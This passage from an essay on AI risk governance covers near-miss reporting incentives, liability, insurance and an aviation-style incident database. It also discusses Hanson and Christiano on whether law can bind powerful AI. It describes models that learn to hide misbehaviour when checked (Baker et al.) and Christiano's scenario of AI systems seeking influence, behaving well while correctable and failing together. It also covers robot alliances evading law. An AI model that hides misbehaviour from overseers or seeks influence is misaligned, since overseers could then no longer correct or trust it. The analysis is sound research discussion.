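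Companies responded unevenly to these warnings. OpenAI paused some of its training and built faster ways to stop its models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help defend others. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote, and Hugging Face had no contract it could use to press its request. The company behind the standard insurance exclusions had begun drafting new ones for AI agents before OpenAI admitted its role.

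Anthropic also mentioned "sweeping regulatory responses" when it warned investors about incidents at other developers, according to Boston 25 News. The possibility of such responses gives careful developers a reason to want their competitors to be safe, but it also gives every developer a reason to keep quiet about its own near misses.

### Suppressing the warning instead of the danger

Damages for near misses could discourage developers from reporting them. Suppose a developer pays $80 million for a near miss it reports, and outsiders discover only one in five of those that go unreported. If the damages are the same either way, a developer that says nothing expects to pay $16 million. Reporting is cheaper only if a developer must pay more than $400 million when a concealed near miss is discovered.

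Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies have few incentives to publicise AI failures and strong reasons to hide them. Insurance against hacking made companies more secretive in some cases. Insurers provided lawyers to oversee investigations, and the lawyers sometimes did not want a record of which defences had been in place, because victims could use it in court. Protecting the company in this way made it harder for anyone to learn from the incident.

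A government could instead make it safer to report incidents. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations from pilots and others. Developers would learn more about near misses from such a database than from lawsuits, but no one would be punished for them. A law that reduces damages for prompt reporting weakens deterrence somewhat to get better information.

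Developers can also suppress warnings without meaning to. Training a model to stop a bad behaviour may remove the cause, or it may teach the model to behave badly only when nobody is checking. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, models under strong pressure hid their misbehaviour. A developer that counts fewer incidents after such training may conclude that the model is safer and give it more freedom.

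The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a larger version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, many AI systems gradually take over important work, whereas the scenario Hanson criticises requires one system to improve suddenly. Some of Christiano's systems come to seek influence because training happened to reward behaviour that looked helpful. They behave well while people can correct them. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes many of them to fail at once, when society depends on them too much to recover.

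In Christiano's account, fixing every small problem quickly can be dangerous, because people may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to accept expensive changes. Hanson's argument that a sudden takeover requires many coincidences does not answer this scenario, which is gradual and involves many systems. But Christiano only describes how things could go wrong, and does not estimate how often hidden influence-seeking would arise or survive testing.

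### Whether law can bind powerful AI

Hanson's confidence that human institutions can survive powerful AI rests largely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that if you had to move to another country, you would want the people there to value your skills, sell you good things cheaply and not rob you. You would care much less about their answers to a values survey. He thinks people should choose robots the same way, preferring capable, law-abiding ones.

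Hanson compares humans living among far more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country. These humans would have few skills to offer, but they could live on what they own if the robots respected property. He thinks this could last if robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

Robots might support laws against robbery even if they didn't care about humans. If no robot or group of robots were stronger than all the others combined, each would benefit from a law that protected it from the rest. A group that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plan. Robots that joined would also help create a world in which majorities rob minorities, and they might be in the next minority.

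However, the law constrains only those it can still punish. No court could punish an AI system with more power than everyone else combined, or an alliance of systems with that much power. Copies of the same model might form such an alliance more easily than millions of people with different interests could.

Robots could also keep applying the law among themselves but stop applying it to humans. The line between humans and machines is so clear that a robot might not fear losing its own legal protection next. Human retirees have better protection, because the workers who might take their savings expect to grow old too. A society with many kinds of robots and close business ties between robots and humans would make that line harder to draw.

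Hanson recognises part of the danger, writing that immigrants could vote to overturn the law or, if they were very unhappy, revolt. One reader of his post replied that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values as well. This is a fair point against treating law and values as alternatives, since a robot that wants to obey the law does not need to fear punishment to do so. Hanson also expects gradual progress by many competing suppliers, which would make it less likely that one system will outgrow the rest.

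Christiano's scenario suggests that law could fail even if nobody overthrew it. He expects AI to be much better at achieving goals people can measure than goals they can't. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might at first prevent more crime, but later find it easier to discourage people from complaining. Courts and regulators would still exist, and their statistics might even improve, while they protected people less and less. A developer could then meet every legal standard and still cause serious harm.

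### No survivors to compare

Selection can favour careful firms only if careless ones do worse. When an accident closes just the firm that caused it, the others keep operating and take its customers. A catastrophe that destroys every firm gives careful ones no such advantage.

In the earlier growth example, careless firms grew by 40% a year and careful firms by 25%, and accidents closed only careless firms. Suppose instead that each year has a chance *q* of a disaster that destroys every firm. The average growth factors are then 1.40(1 − *q*) and 1.25(1 − *q*). The ratio between them is

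1.40(1 − *q*) / 1.25(1 − *q*) = 1.12.

While the market lasts, careless firms gain 12% a year on careful ones, whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1% or 20%, because a disaster would end the market for both groups. If the two groups start at equal size, careless firms hold about 76% of the market after ten years without a disaster. With a yearly risk of 2%, there is an 18% chance that a disaster ends the market before then.

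Firms also cannot learn from a disaster that would leave no one able to study it. As long as anyone can examine the record, that disaster has not happened, so a careless industry will have as clean a record as a careful one. Managers choosing a firm to copy will see only that the careless firms grew faster.

If a catastrophe left some countries or companies intact, the survivors could still compare their actions with those of the others, and those that had been more careful might take over. But if the disaster spread through computer networks or as a disease, survival might depend more on geography or luck than on care, and a developer's system could kill people on another continent.

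Deterrence depends on what managers expect, so it does not require anyone to survive the harm. Human extinction would kill developers and their families too, which gives developers a selfish reason to prevent it. Weil objects that this reason is much weaker than it should be, given that extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent all future generations. A manager who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying in exchange for a fortune might therefore impose the same risk on everyone else.
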